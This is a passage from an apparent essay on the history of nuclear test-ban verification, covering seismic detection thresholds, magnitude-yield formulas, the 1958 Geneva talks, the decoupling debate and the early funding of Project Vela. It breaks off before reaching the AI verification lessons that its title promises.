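# Test-ban verification research from Project Vela to the CTBT, and its lessons for the timing of AI verification research

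## How distant nuclear explosions are detected, and what a detection threshold is

Test-ban verification means checking whether states that have agreed to restrict nuclear testing are keeping to the agreement. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, sends sound through air or water, scatters radioactive material and, if it is above ground, gives off an intense flash. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can record some of these effects. The United States began to build this kind of monitoring capability in the late 1940s, before any treaty on testing existed. Seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the Earth, became the central method because underground tests are the easiest to hide.

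Three treaties set the monitoring task. The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground testing legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of every size. A kiloton (kt) was originally the energy of a thousand tons of TNT and is now defined as a trillion calories. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, estimates the yield of the Hiroshima bomb at about 13 kt.

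### Signals and sensors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Monitoring Nuclear Testing is Getting Easier* defines a signal as a change in the environment that people can detect, interpret and attribute to a nuclear explosion. The signals depend on where the device explodes. If it explodes in the atmosphere, satellites can see the flash and detect the electromagnetic pulse, a short, intense burst of radiation produced by the explosion's electric currents. Detectors on the ground record the blast as infrasound, which is sound too low for humans to hear. Wind carries radioactive particles and gases to collecting stations and to aircraft fitted with filters.

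Water carries sound very well, so hydrophones (underwater microphones) can detect even a small explosion in the deep ocean from far away. Some of the sound passes into rock when it reaches an island or a coast, where seismometers record it. Space has no air or rock to carry a wave, so satellites detect explosions there with optical and radiation sensors. Rock blocks the flash of an underground explosion, so detection relies on the shaking of the ground, radioactive gas that may seep up through fractures, and any drilling or surface collapse visible in satellite images.

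These methods differ in how small an explosion they can detect. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) repeats decade-old estimates of what the CTBT's International Monitoring System (IMS) could detect once complete, if nobody tried to evade it. The network would detect underwater explosions of one ton and underground explosions of 10 to 100 tons, but for underground explosions below a few kilotons, inspectors might have to visit the site to confirm that the explosion was nuclear. In the atmosphere, it could establish that a test was nuclear above 500 to 1,000 tons. Of the signals the network records, only radioactive debris can prove by itself that an explosion was nuclear. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts the delay for this evidence at ten days to two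 weeks, since the wind has to carry the debris to a station and a laboratory has to analyse it.

### Waves through rock

A nuclear device releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second. Underground, this makes a bubble of vaporised rock and bomb material at about a million degrees. A shock wave spreads from the bubble and crushes the rock it passes through. The wave weakens with distance until it only squeezes the rock, which then springs back. These cycles of squeezing and release travel onward as seismic waves.

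Body waves, the seismic waves that travel through the Earth's deep interior, are of two kinds. P-waves (primary, because they arrive first) move the rock back and forth along their direction of travel, as sound waves do. S-waves (secondary) shake the rock at right angles to their direction of travel, move at about half the speed of P-waves, and cannot pass through liquids. An explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock almost equally in every direction, so it produces mainly P-waves. An earthquake, in which two blocks of crust slip past each other, produces mainly S-waves. Real explosions also produce some S-waves, because the cavity they create is never perfectly round and the blast can release stress already stored in the rock, so the two sources differ only in their proportions of P-waves and S-waves.

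Surface waves spread along the outside of the Earth. They travel more slowly than body waves and also oscillate more slowly, typically once in about 20 seconds, compared with once in 0.3 to 5 seconds for distant body waves. Regional waves are confined to the crust and the top of the mantle, the thick layer of hot rock beneath it. The strongest of them, the Lg wave, consists of shear motion that reflects back and forth between the surface and the base of the crust.

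The seismic waves a station can use depend on its distance from the explosion. P-waves from a shallow source weaken out to about 1,000 km. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 km, in what seismologists call the shadow zone, they become faint or vanish because a layer of slower rock in the upper mantle spreads them out. Beyond this zone, P-waves that have traveled deeper reach the surface, and their strength changes little from about 2,000 to 9,000 km. Recording at these distances, called teleseismic, lets a state monitor a large country from outside its borders, and the signals are fairly simple to interpret. Recording within about 2,000 km is called regional. The waves there are usually stronger and richer in high frequencies, but their shape depends on the local crust, so analysts have to study each region separately.

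For small explosions, regional signals may be the only ones available. The Soviet Union is now known to have carried out 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, its main test site, in East Kazakhstan. Western seismologists documented most of them at the time from teleseismic signals. Archives of regional recordings from Central Asia opened after the Soviet Union broke up. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) reports that these recordings revealed 26 explosions that distant stations had missed, most of them below 1 kt.

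Background noise, rather than the seismometer's sensitivity, usually limits detection. A seismometer is essentially a heavy mass on a spring inside a frame fixed to the ground. When the ground moves, the frame moves with it while the mass tends to stay put, and electronics amplify the difference, down to movements about as small as the spacing between atoms. An instrument this sensitive also records wind, ocean waves and traffic. To reduce the effect of this noise, engineers put seismometers in boreholes or group them into arrays. A wave from a given direction reaches each sensor in an array at a predictable time, so a computer can align the records and add them, which strengthens the signal and partly cancels the random noise. NORESS, an array in Norway with 25 sensors in a circle 3 km across, recorded a 0.25 kt Soviet test from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times the noise.

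### From a signal to an explosion of known size

A station detects a signal when the ground motion in some band of frequencies rises clearly above the noise, so detection can depend on the choice of band. In one Norwegian recording, waves from a large earthquake that arrived slightly earlier hide the signal from a Soviet explosion of about half a kiloton. Filtering out the lower frequencies makes the signal visible.

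Analysts then have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, a step called association. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) estimates that about ten earthquakes a day send out waves as strong as those of a 1.7 kt test in Nevada, so a signal of the right size at one station is very weak evidence of a test. The Office of Technology Assessment accordingly counted an event as detected only when enough stations had recorded it to locate it.

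Locating an event means finding its latitude, longitude, depth and time. These four unknowns require at least four measurements, usually the arrival times of the P-wave at four stations. A computer guesses a position, calculates when the waves should have arrived, and adjusts the guess to minimise the mismatch with the actual times. The result includes an error ellipse, an area with a 95 per cent chance of containing the event. For the CTBT, this area must be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres for events on land, a limit that comes from the treaty's rules for on-site inspection, in which inspectors visit the place of a suspicious event.

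To identify a seismic event, that is, to work out what caused it, seismologists first look at its location and depth. More than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep to be explosions or in implausible places for a test. For the rest, seismologists compare the strengths of different wave types, chiefly surface waves and body waves. Mining blasts are a separate problem because they are also explosions. Large ones usually consist of many charges fired about a fifth of a second apart, which can leave a recognisable pattern, but a blast without that pattern may still be chemical. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1989) wrote that no seismic method could then reliably distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one of similar yield.

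The last step depends on the treaty. Under the TTBT, the monitoring state had to estimate an explosion's yield (the energy it released) to see whether it exceeded 150 kt. Under a total ban, yield matters less, and the last step is to attribute the explosion to a state. Location is generally enough to do this for an underground explosion, but it might not be for a device set off on a ship in mid-ocean.

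### Magnitude and yield

Seismologists measure the size of an event by its magnitude. For body-wave magnitude, written mb, they take the largest ground movement A in the first few seconds of the P-wave, divide it by the period T of the wave, take the logarithm to base ten, and add a correction B for the distance and depth of the event:

mb = log (A/T) + B

Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, uses the same idea with waves that have a period of about 20 seconds. The scale is logarithmic, so a difference of one unit means a tenfold difference in ground motion, and a difference of 0.3 means a factor of about two.

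To get from magnitude to yield, seismologists plot the magnitudes of explosions whose yields they already know and fit a line through the points:

mb = a + b log Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, a is the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion, and b is the amount by which magnitude rises when yield rises tenfold. For an unfamiliar site, a and b have to be estimated from data because they can't be derived from first principles. The formula apparently in use in the United States in 1959 had a = 3.9 and b = 2/3. If a network measures an underground explosion at magnitude 4.75, this formula gives log₁₀ Y = (4.75 − 3.9) / (2/3) = 1.275, or a yield of about 19 kt. Richards and Zavales compare this with two later formulas.

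| Formula | Where it applies | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| mb = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | Nevada, as understood in 1959 | about 19 kt |
| mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, explosions in wet tuff (1981) | about 10 kt |
| mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Semipalatinsk, East Kazakhstan (1992) | about 2.5 kt |

The first two lines describe the same American test site, and the yield falls from 19 to 10 kt between them because seismologists had many more explosions to fit by 1981. The fall from 10 to 2.5 kt reflects a real difference between two sites. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* supports this with a separate fit for the Soviet site, whose constants of 4.48 and 0.79 put magnitude 4.75 at 2.2 kt.

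Some of these differences arise close to the bomb. Hard or water-soaked rock transmits the energy efficiently, while dry, porous rock absorbs it. An explosion in alluvium, loose sediment, gives a signal about one-seventh as large as the same explosion in tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, and one-fourteenth as large as in granite. The difference between alluvium and tuff is about 0.85 magnitude units. A state could also deliberately weaken the signal by firing the device in a large cavity, which is called decoupling.

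The rest arises as the waves travel to the station. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs the short-period P-waves on which mb depends, while the cool mantle under East Kazakhstan lets them through. The Office of Technology Assessment put the effect at 0.3 to 0.4 of a magnitude unit, roughly a factor of two in the size of the wave. Much of the evidence does not depend on explosions. The western United States has a high flow of heat from below, and P-waves travel slowly just under its crust. Surface waves and Lg waves mostly stay above the hot zone, so comparing them with P-waves from the same explosion reveals the loss.

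A ban on tests above magnitude 4.75 would therefore be unequal, permitting explosions of about 10 kt in Nevada but only 2.5 kt in East Kazakhstan. The parties can correct for this through calibration. To calibrate a site, they set off explosions of independently measured yield there and record them at the stations that will later do the monitoring.

### What a threshold states

A detection threshold is the smallest explosion that a monitoring system can reliably detect. Locating an explosion, identifying it as nuclear, and estimating its yield each have their own thresholds. One good station may detect a wave that is too faint for the three other stations needed to locate its source. To identify the event, analysts want surface waves or S-waves as well as the first P-wave, and these are often weak from an explosion. Yield estimates can fail even for explosions that are easy to detect, because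 surface waves from explosions below about 50 kt may not be measurable at teleseismic distances. Ringdal held that the identification threshold is necessarily higher than the detection threshold. The National Research Council said in 2012 that the two can be the same where seismologists have calibrated regional signals well, so the gap depends on how thoroughly they have studied a region.

A detection threshold given only as "1 kt" is therefore of little use. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) defined its thresholds as the magnitude at which four or more stations would detect an event with 90 per cent probability. By this definition, OTA expected about a dozen arrays outside the Soviet Union to achieve a threshold of magnitude 3.5 inside it, which corresponds to less than 1 kt for an unmuffled explosion. Thirty arrays inside the country would probably lower the threshold to 2.5. OTA's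 cautious forecast for 1991 was a worldwide threshold of 4.2 using openly available stations. A single large array in Norway had a potential threshold of 2.0 to 2.5 for the land west of the Urals and 2.5 to 3.5 for Siberia.

The confidence level matters just as much, and the two sides have reason to choose different ones. A monitoring state wants a high chance of detecting a test, while a state testing in secret wants a high chance of escaping detection and so has to stay well below the size that the network detects 90 per cent of the time. The National Academies put the IMS's 90 per cent detection threshold for unmuffled explosions well below 1 kt worldwide. They also estimated that, on most northern continents, a tester who wanted no more than a 10 per cent risk of detection would have to stay below 1 kt even with full decoupling.

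Lowering a detection threshold gets harder with each step. The National Research Council explained in 1997 that the number of events rises steeply as magnitude falls, while fewer stations record each one, and only from nearby. Above magnitude 4.5, detection was straightforward with enough stations. The magnitudes of small events are also overestimated, because stations where the signal sinks below the noise report nothing and the average of the others comes out too high. For years this made American networks look less sensitive than they were, since the small events they detected were 0.2 to 0.4 magnitude units smaller than estimated.

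### Technical capability and political adequacy

These figures measure what a system can detect and how often. Whether that is good enough for a treaty is a political question, and better instruments will not settle it, because every network misses explosions below some size. The article *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concludes that even extensive arrays inside a country could not guarantee identifying every underground explosion, and leaves the acceptable risk to each nation's political and military judgment.

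The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to a treaty that keeps each party on its own side of a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to deter a crossing depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the far bank. Likewise, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1 kt test may satisfy someone who thinks the test would teach a weapons designer little and that being caught would seriously harm the cheat, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks the opposite, even if they agree on the seismology. Richards and Zavales wrote that governments in test-ban debates repeatedly made the mistake of asking technical experts both what could be detected and whether that was acceptable, and that the answer to the second question was then treated as science.

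## 1957 to 1960: a monitoring system is agreed, then new data undo the agreement

Governments first put both questions to scientists in 1958, when the evidence on underground tests came from a single explosion. Fallout had made the matter urgent. The 15-megaton American Bravo test of 1954 had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and many physicians and biologists warned of genetic damage if testing went on. The United States wanted a control system before it signed any ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first and regarded inspection as an aid to American spying. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, the Soviet delegation made some concessions, accepting control posts on Soviet soil and a British suggestion that technical groups study how to monitor a ban.

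### One explosion in Nevada

On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7 kt device, in a tunnel under a mesa at the Nevada Test Site. It was the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products in the rock. The weapons laboratories wanted to test regardless of the weather, because in 1956 they had waited up to three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. Detection was a secondary concern, and although the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, announced the test in advance, seismological stations tried to record it at their own expense. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based on negotiating records and interviews, report that the signal was picked up by a number of stations within about 1,050 km and by two farther away, the more distant in Fairbanks,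 Alaska.

The Commission told the public that the signal had reached 400 km at most. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km, the distance to Fairbanks. The new figure was misleading too. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan record contains many other signals of about the same size within the same 24 hours, so an analyst who did not know when to look would have had little reason to pick out Rainier.

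In January 1958 James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, set up a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe to judge whether the United States could detect violations of a test ban, and how a ban would affect each side's weapons programme. Its eleven members came mostly from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces and other government agencies. None was a seismologist, though the panel could consult some. It reported to the National Security Council in late March. According to the declassified text, the panel recommended about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, along with mobile inspection teams and occasional overflights, though Richards and Zavales give the recommendation as 24 stations in the Soviet Union. The panel expected about 2,500 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union and China as strong as a 1 kt explosion. The stations would identify 88 per cent of these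 as earthquakes, leaving about 300 for inspectors to investigate. At 5 kt and above, about 35 events a year would remain in doubt.

These numbers rested on Rainier and on a rule for scaling it up. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) circulated the panel's technical appendices, in one of which Bethe and the physicist Harold Brown set out the rule. Records of quarry blasts suggested that ground motion grows as the 1.2 power of the energy released, while theory suggested the square root. For a tenfold increase in yield, the quarry rule gives about 16 times the ground motion and the square root about three times. Bethe and Brown used the quarry rule but noted that it had to fail at some yield, since by about 100 kt it would imply that all the bomb's energy became seismic waves. They described the experimental data on several such points as "lacking or insufficient", and the panel asked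 for more nuclear tests to settle them. When Bethe presented the report, the National Security Council spent about 45 minutes on it, about five of them on detection, according to Jacobson and Stein.

### The Conference of Experts

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The United States was about to begin its own series and needed a reply. In a letter of 28 April Eisenhower repeated an earlier offer of technical talks, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow the talks, but American officials meant that the talks would show whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the offer on 9 May, which surprised most policy-makers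 in Washington. The American delegation had little more than five weeks to prepare.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the delegation to treat its task as a "purely scientific technical job". But the number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the system had to detect, and nobody in Washington would specify that size. Jacobson and Stein regard this choice as essentially a political judgment that belonged at the highest level. Several scientists urged the administration to make it, but the administration left it to the delegation.

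The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk, a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western side. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The experts agreed fairly easily on explosions in the air and the sea because they could learn from many past tests. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, by the American participant Herbert Scoville, describes how the Soviet scientists calculated from theory how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter distances. The Soviet side accepted the Western text with minor changes.

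The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, Rainier. The Soviet scientists proposed supplementing these data with theory and records of TNT explosions, but the Americans replied that the Rainier data were too inconsistent to extrapolate from.

Analysts relied on only one property of the P-wave to tell explosions from earthquakes, the direction of its first motion. In an explosion, the first movement at every station should be a compression, which lifts the ground. The slip of an earthquake compresses the rock in some directions and stretches it in others, so the ground first moves up in two quarters of the compass and down in the other two. One clear downward first movement therefore identifies an event as an earthquake. Upward first movements at every station don't prove that an explosion happened, because all the stations that recorded the event may lie in an upward quarter.

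The experts agreed that identifying 90 per cent of earthquakes required at least five stations with a signal strong enough to show the first motion. Swapping a few wires in a seismograph reverses its record and makes an explosion look like an earthquake, so the Western experts refused to depend on stations run by the country under suspicion.

The conference had three designs to choose from.

| Design | Control posts | Expected performance against underground tests |
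|---|---|---|
| Soviet (Fedorov) | 100 to 110, supplemented by existing earthquake stations | By a Western estimate for the posts alone, detects and identifies 5% of explosions at 1 kt, 50% at 5 kt and 90% at 20 kt |
| American (Brown and Richard Latter) | about 650 | Detects and identifies 90% of explosions at 1 kt |
| British (William Penney) | 160 to 170 on land, plus about 10 ships | Identifies 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt, and a small percentage at 1 kt |

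The Soviet delegation based the spacing of its posts on the distance at which they could detect the sound of atmospheric explosions. Brown and Richard Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, designed a system in which five stations would record the first motion from a 1 kt explosion. Fedorov made clear that the Soviet Union would not accept a system that large. Penney, the head of the British delegation, kept the American method but raised the yield to 5 kt, which cut the number of posts by almost three quarters. Each post would have an array of about ten seismometers and a staff of about thirty. Posts would be 1,000 km apart in earthquake zones and up to 1,700 km apart in seismically quiet continental regions.

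Fisk asked Washington whether this system carried an acceptable risk and got no answer. He also suggested a report describing all three designs and their limits, but Fedorov would sign only a report with a single design. On 11 August the two sides settled on Penney's. Scoville thought the Soviet delegation had conceded a good deal, since its own method called for 130 posts for 5 kt. It also agreed to 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, to foreign observers on some air-sampling flights and to the principle of inspection. Scoville concluded that the Soviet Union was not planning to test in secret, because its delegates had pressed for a system sensitive to 1 kt.

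The 90 per cent in Penney's design was the share of earthquakes that analysts could recognise as earthquakes. The rest amounted to between 20 and 100 events a year at 5 kt or more, and only an on-site inspection could identify them. Inspections would be difficult, as investigators at Rainier took more than two months to find radioactive material even though they knew where the bomb had exploded. The experts also left open who would order an inspection. The Western side wanted one for every unidentified event, while the Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

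The final communiqué described a "workable and effective" system with "certain capabilities and limitations". Eisenhower called the finding most important, especially because Soviet experts agreed with it, and offered to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' report. He also offered to suspend American tests for a year from the opening of the talks on 31 October. All three nuclear powers tested intensively in the weeks before that date.

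### What the Hardtack II tests changed

Hardtack II, the American test series that October, produced the first new underground data. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), the historian Barth counts seven underground explosions, five of which produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight and consider only two, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (19 kt), good enough for judging the Geneva system.

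When American seismologists compared these records with Rainier's, they found that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude. Seven nearby stations had given unusually high readings, and the analysts had inflated the average by leaving out three others within the same distance that had recorded nothing. They lowered their estimate from 4.25 to 4.06. The correction was well within the 0.4 margin of error, but it mattered because weaker earthquakes are more common, so analysts would have to distinguish an explosion of a given size from more earthquakes.

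First motion was also less useful than expected. The Geneva experts had assumed that an analyst could read its direction when it was twice as large as the background noise. After Blanca and Logan, whose first motions were unexpectedly small, American scientists asked for it to be three times as large as the noise. Below that level, noise can hide an explosion's first upward swing, leading the analyst to mistake the downward swing that follows for the start of the wave, and the explosion for an earthquake.

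The scientists who briefed the American and British negotiators in Geneva in late November thought the new results lay within experimental error. Reviewers in Washington later judged them more serious. On 5 January 1959 the American delegate, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that there would be at least ten times as many unidentified events at 5 kt as the experts had estimated, and that the Geneva system would reach its 90 per cent level at about 20 kt instead of 5 kt. The President's Science Advisory Committee had approved the analysis, though some members later felt it had acted too hastily.

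Later that month Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist who had led the evaluation, gave the US Senate his own estimate that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes worldwide each year would be indistinguishable from a 5 kt explosion. Richards and Zavales report that he placed 100 to 500 of these in the Soviet Union and China (Jacobson and Stein give 100 to 600). A treaty that required a visit to each would have meant hundreds of inspections a year. Later research overturned the estimate and the assumptions behind it.

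| Quantity | Romney, 1959 | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or more | about 20,000 | about 7,500 |
| Lowest magnitude that a global network detects reliably | about 4 to 4.5 | about 3 to 3.5, with fewer stations |
| Magnitude of a 5 kt explosion | about 4.4 | about 4.5 in Nevada, 5.0 at Semipalatinsk |
| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that resemble a 5 kt explosion | 100 to 500 | close to zero |

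The magnitudes for 5 kt follow from the formulas for the two test sites in the previous section. Every error in the table made monitoring look harder than it was. Romney had three explosions to work from, all in the same kind of rock at one site, and Jacobson and Stein note that nobody knew whether a formula based on them would hold elsewhere. He was also counting earthquakes that could not be ruled out as explosions from their first motion. By the early 1970s, when the correction had become clear, seismologists had better ways of telling earthquakes from explosions.

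### A theory of muffled explosions

A second challenge to the agreement came from the physicist Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban. Teller had unfairly accused the Bethe panel of ignoring deliberate evasion. Bethe and Brown had written in their appendix that a large chamber might cut the seismic energy by a factor of ten, but at Geneva Bethe presented a paper concluding that a cavity could not muffle an explosion. After the conference, Teller asked scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory and at RAND to look for ways to evade the agreed system. Most of their ideas were impractical, but Albert Latter of RAND returned to the cavity and decided that Bethe's calculation did not apply to a large enough one.

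A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, sending out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, its energy spreads through a much greater volume before it reaches the walls, and the pressure on them is too low to deform them permanently. The rock gives slightly and springs back, so the seismic wave is far weaker. Latter calculated that a cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, in which case a 300 kt explosion would look like a 1 kt explosion.

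Bethe supported a ban, but he accepted the theory. The Berkner Panel, which Killian had appointed to find improvements to the Geneva system, thought a tenfold reduction more likely. It was still unclear whether a state could dig such a cavity in secret, or how much a real one would muffle an explosion. The theory also distorted the public debate, because the US government kept it classified until October 1959. Critics of the ban publicly cited the Hardtack data, although decoupling worried them more, and supporters could not answer the decoupling argument because they had not heard it.

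### Technical Working Group II

Soviet diplomats refused for months to discuss the new data. In November 1959 they agreed to, and Fedorov and Fisk met again in Geneva, leading their delegations in Technical Working Group II. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and the American results as mere opinions. Barth, who read the verbatim records, found that the two delegations disagreed about the instruments, the data, the magnitude scale and the theory of decoupling.

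The Soviet delegation's weakest argument was about instruments. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with the Benioff seismograph, which differed somewhat from the type the experts had specified in 1958, and the Soviet delegation argued that this made the data irrelevant. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph, Soviet ones included, met the specification. The Americans also had a study of small chemical explosions in which their instruments had outperformed the specified type.

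Other Soviet objections were sounder. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Blanca and Logan had been calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The seismologist Yurii Riznichenko also wanted to leave out every station between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion, because most of that range lies in the shadow zone, where the structure of the Earth systematically lowers the readings. The American average for Blanca was 4.8 with these stations included. The Soviets left them out, along with two Californian stations that had given very low readings, and got 5.1. Romney defended the use of all the data, and the American statistician John Tukey said that other statisticians would look at anyone who followed the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way". Tukey had a point about the Californian stations, since excluding readings for being low biases the average. His criticism is weaker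 for the shadow zone, because adding more stations does not average out a systematic error.

The choice of data decided the formula for magnitude. The American delegation proposed

M = 3.65 + log Y

and the Soviet delegation

M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The American and Soviet lines relating magnitude to yield meet at about 45 kt and move apart as the yield falls, so the disagreement was greatest for the small explosions that mattered most. At 1 kt the American line gives magnitude 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1 kt explosion. The American delegation now estimated 25,000, while the Soviet delegation estimated 7,400 and then, in its final report, 3,000.

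The formula that seismologists fitted to Nevada explosions in 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92 at 1 kt, almost exactly halfway between the two. The comparison is rough because the delegations were also arguing over which of three magnitude scales to use, and the scales differed slightly. Fedorov said the discussion of magnitudes was "boiling down to horse-trading".

Decoupling caused the most anger. Bethe and Albert Latter presented the theory, and Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists seemed stunned, since it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. One Soviet expert answered that a cavity would have essentially no effect on the signal, and another that it might strengthen it. Fedorov asked whether Latter, who had written a book with Teller against a ban, had come to help end testing or to prevent a ban. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet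 side eventually conceded that the theory was valid but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. Barth, however, writes that they rejected it as speculation to the end. The British delegation reported small TNT tests that seemed to support the theory.

The scientists also failed to agree on when to inspect. The Soviet delegation wanted to inspect only events with positive signs of an explosion. The Western delegations answered that seismologists knew of no such signs, and proposed rules that, by the Soviet account, would have opened most recorded events to inspection. The group finished its work without a joint statement. Its report had one annex of agreed technical improvements and three more giving the separate views of the Soviet, British and American delegations.

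### A threshold at magnitude 4.75

On 11 February 1960 the United States changed its approach and proposed a treaty that would immediately ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, along with underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with a yield of about 20 kt. Smaller underground tests would stay legal while the three powers did joint research to lower the limit. Inspectors would visit about 30 per cent of unidentified events, an average of about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. This implies that the Americans expected more than sixty such events a year there.

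On 19 March Tsarapkin accepted the threshold and the joint research. He added a moratorium on tests below the threshold and offered no inspection quota. By May the two sides were bargaining over the first control posts. The United States wanted 47, with 21 in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union wanted 68, with 15 on its own territory.

There was already a hint that this threshold would restrict the Soviet Union more tightly than the United States. On 3 March 1960 Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, and the United States received a report that the seismic waves matched those of a 5 kt nuclear explosion under Rainier conditions. Albert Latter would not accept the report without confirming details. Richards and Zavales would now expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5, so the Soviet figure was about right.

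Barth argues that the 1959 talks failed because political aims shaped how each delegation interpreted uncertain evidence. The scientists divided strictly by nationality. The Soviet experts defended the 1958 report because their government wanted an immediate ban, while the Americans, who distrusted the Soviet Union, stressed the difficulties of monitoring. In 1962 the political scientist Robert Gilpin had blamed only the Soviet side, accusing it of specious arguments. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had been instructed to seek disagreement.

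Bethe's conduct fits Barth's account only in part. He argued for decoupling against his own political preference, so at least one American based his position on the physics. But he was still on the American side, and national loyalty would have led him to the same position as his scientific convictions. The Geneva talks of 1958 are better evidence that data could change a delegation's position. The Soviet government wanted a ban then too, and its scientists had the same reason to make detection look easy, but they gave up their figures for sound waves when the Western side produced more than 200 observations. In 1959 the Americans could offer data from only a few underground explosions, all in Nevada.

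## 1959 to 1963: Project Vela and the treaty that left out underground tests

The Hardtack II data and the decoupling theory left the United States unable to defend the system it had agreed to in Geneva. When Killian asked for ways to improve the system, the Berkner Panel, chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner, mainly proposed a research program. The Department of Defense began funding the research in September 1959, while Soviet diplomats were still refusing to discuss the new data.

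### The Berkner Panel

Bethe's 1958 panel had included no seismologists. The National Academies credit the Berkner report of 16 March 1959 to fourteen people, including the seismologists Hugo Benioff, Frank Press, Jack Oliver and Carl Romney, as well as Bethe and Tukey.

Their most immediate proposal was to put 100 seismometers at each control post instead of 10. Adding the records of N seismometers multiplies the signal by N but the random noise only by √N, if the noise differs from one instrument to the next. Ten times as many instruments should therefore improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √10, or about three. After Hardtack II, American scientists had decided they needed a ratio of three instead of two to read a first motion, so in theory the larger arrays more than made up for the stricter requirement.

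The panel also proposed unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake zones and expected them to identify 98 per cent of events the size of a 1 kt explosion. The Geneva experts had planned posts 1,000 km apart in such zones, so the new spacing required roughly 35 times as many stations for the same area. Many would have had to be in the Soviet Union, whose government was already resisting a much smaller number.

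For the longer term, the panel suggested seismometers in deep boreholes, a programme of chemical explosions, and computers to reconstruct the shape of the original wave. It wanted modern instruments at 100 to 200 of the world's existing earthquake stations as soon as possible. Richards and Zavales give the budget as about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for chemical and nuclear test explosions. US national support for pure seismology before 1960 was about $0.7 million a year, so the proposed $18 million was about 26 times as much.

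The panel included many seismologists and could be expected to recommend spending on seismology, but the field was poorly prepared for the task. Only a few dozen institutions worldwide practised it, and they rarely shared their paper records. The Department of Defense had already supported some of the work. *Maurice Ewing, Frank Press, and the long-period seismographs at Lamont and Caltech* (2014) describes how the department paid for the first successful instruments for recording slow surface waves, which Columbia University's Lamont observatory developed in the early 1950s.

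### Following the money

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's office for long-range research, took charge of the programme. According to the National Research Council, the department started the work on 2 September 1959, and a few weeks later ARPA signed Order 102, which funded Air Force research on methods of monitoring nuclear tests. The programme, which became Project Vela, aimed to lower the detection threshold, find reliable ways of identifying explosions, and develop techniques for on-site inspection, including more accurate location.

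Eisenhower announced the expansion of the programme in May 1960, the month the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The incident wrecked the Paris summit and, with it, the best chance of an early treaty. In *Vela Uniform*, a talk to petroleum geologists, Bates (1961) said the underground part of the programme spent $10 million in its first fiscal year and was spending at a rate of about $66 million a year in the next. By then it was the largest research effort on the solid Earth in the United States. Bates said the goal was to markedly improve detection and identification within two years.

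The National Research Council puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, not adjusted for inflation. That is about $20 million a year over ten years, close to what the Berkner Panel had recommended. At the early rate of $66 million a year, it would have lasted only three years, so either the rate fell or much of the money went to other things, such as test explosions.

### What Vela built

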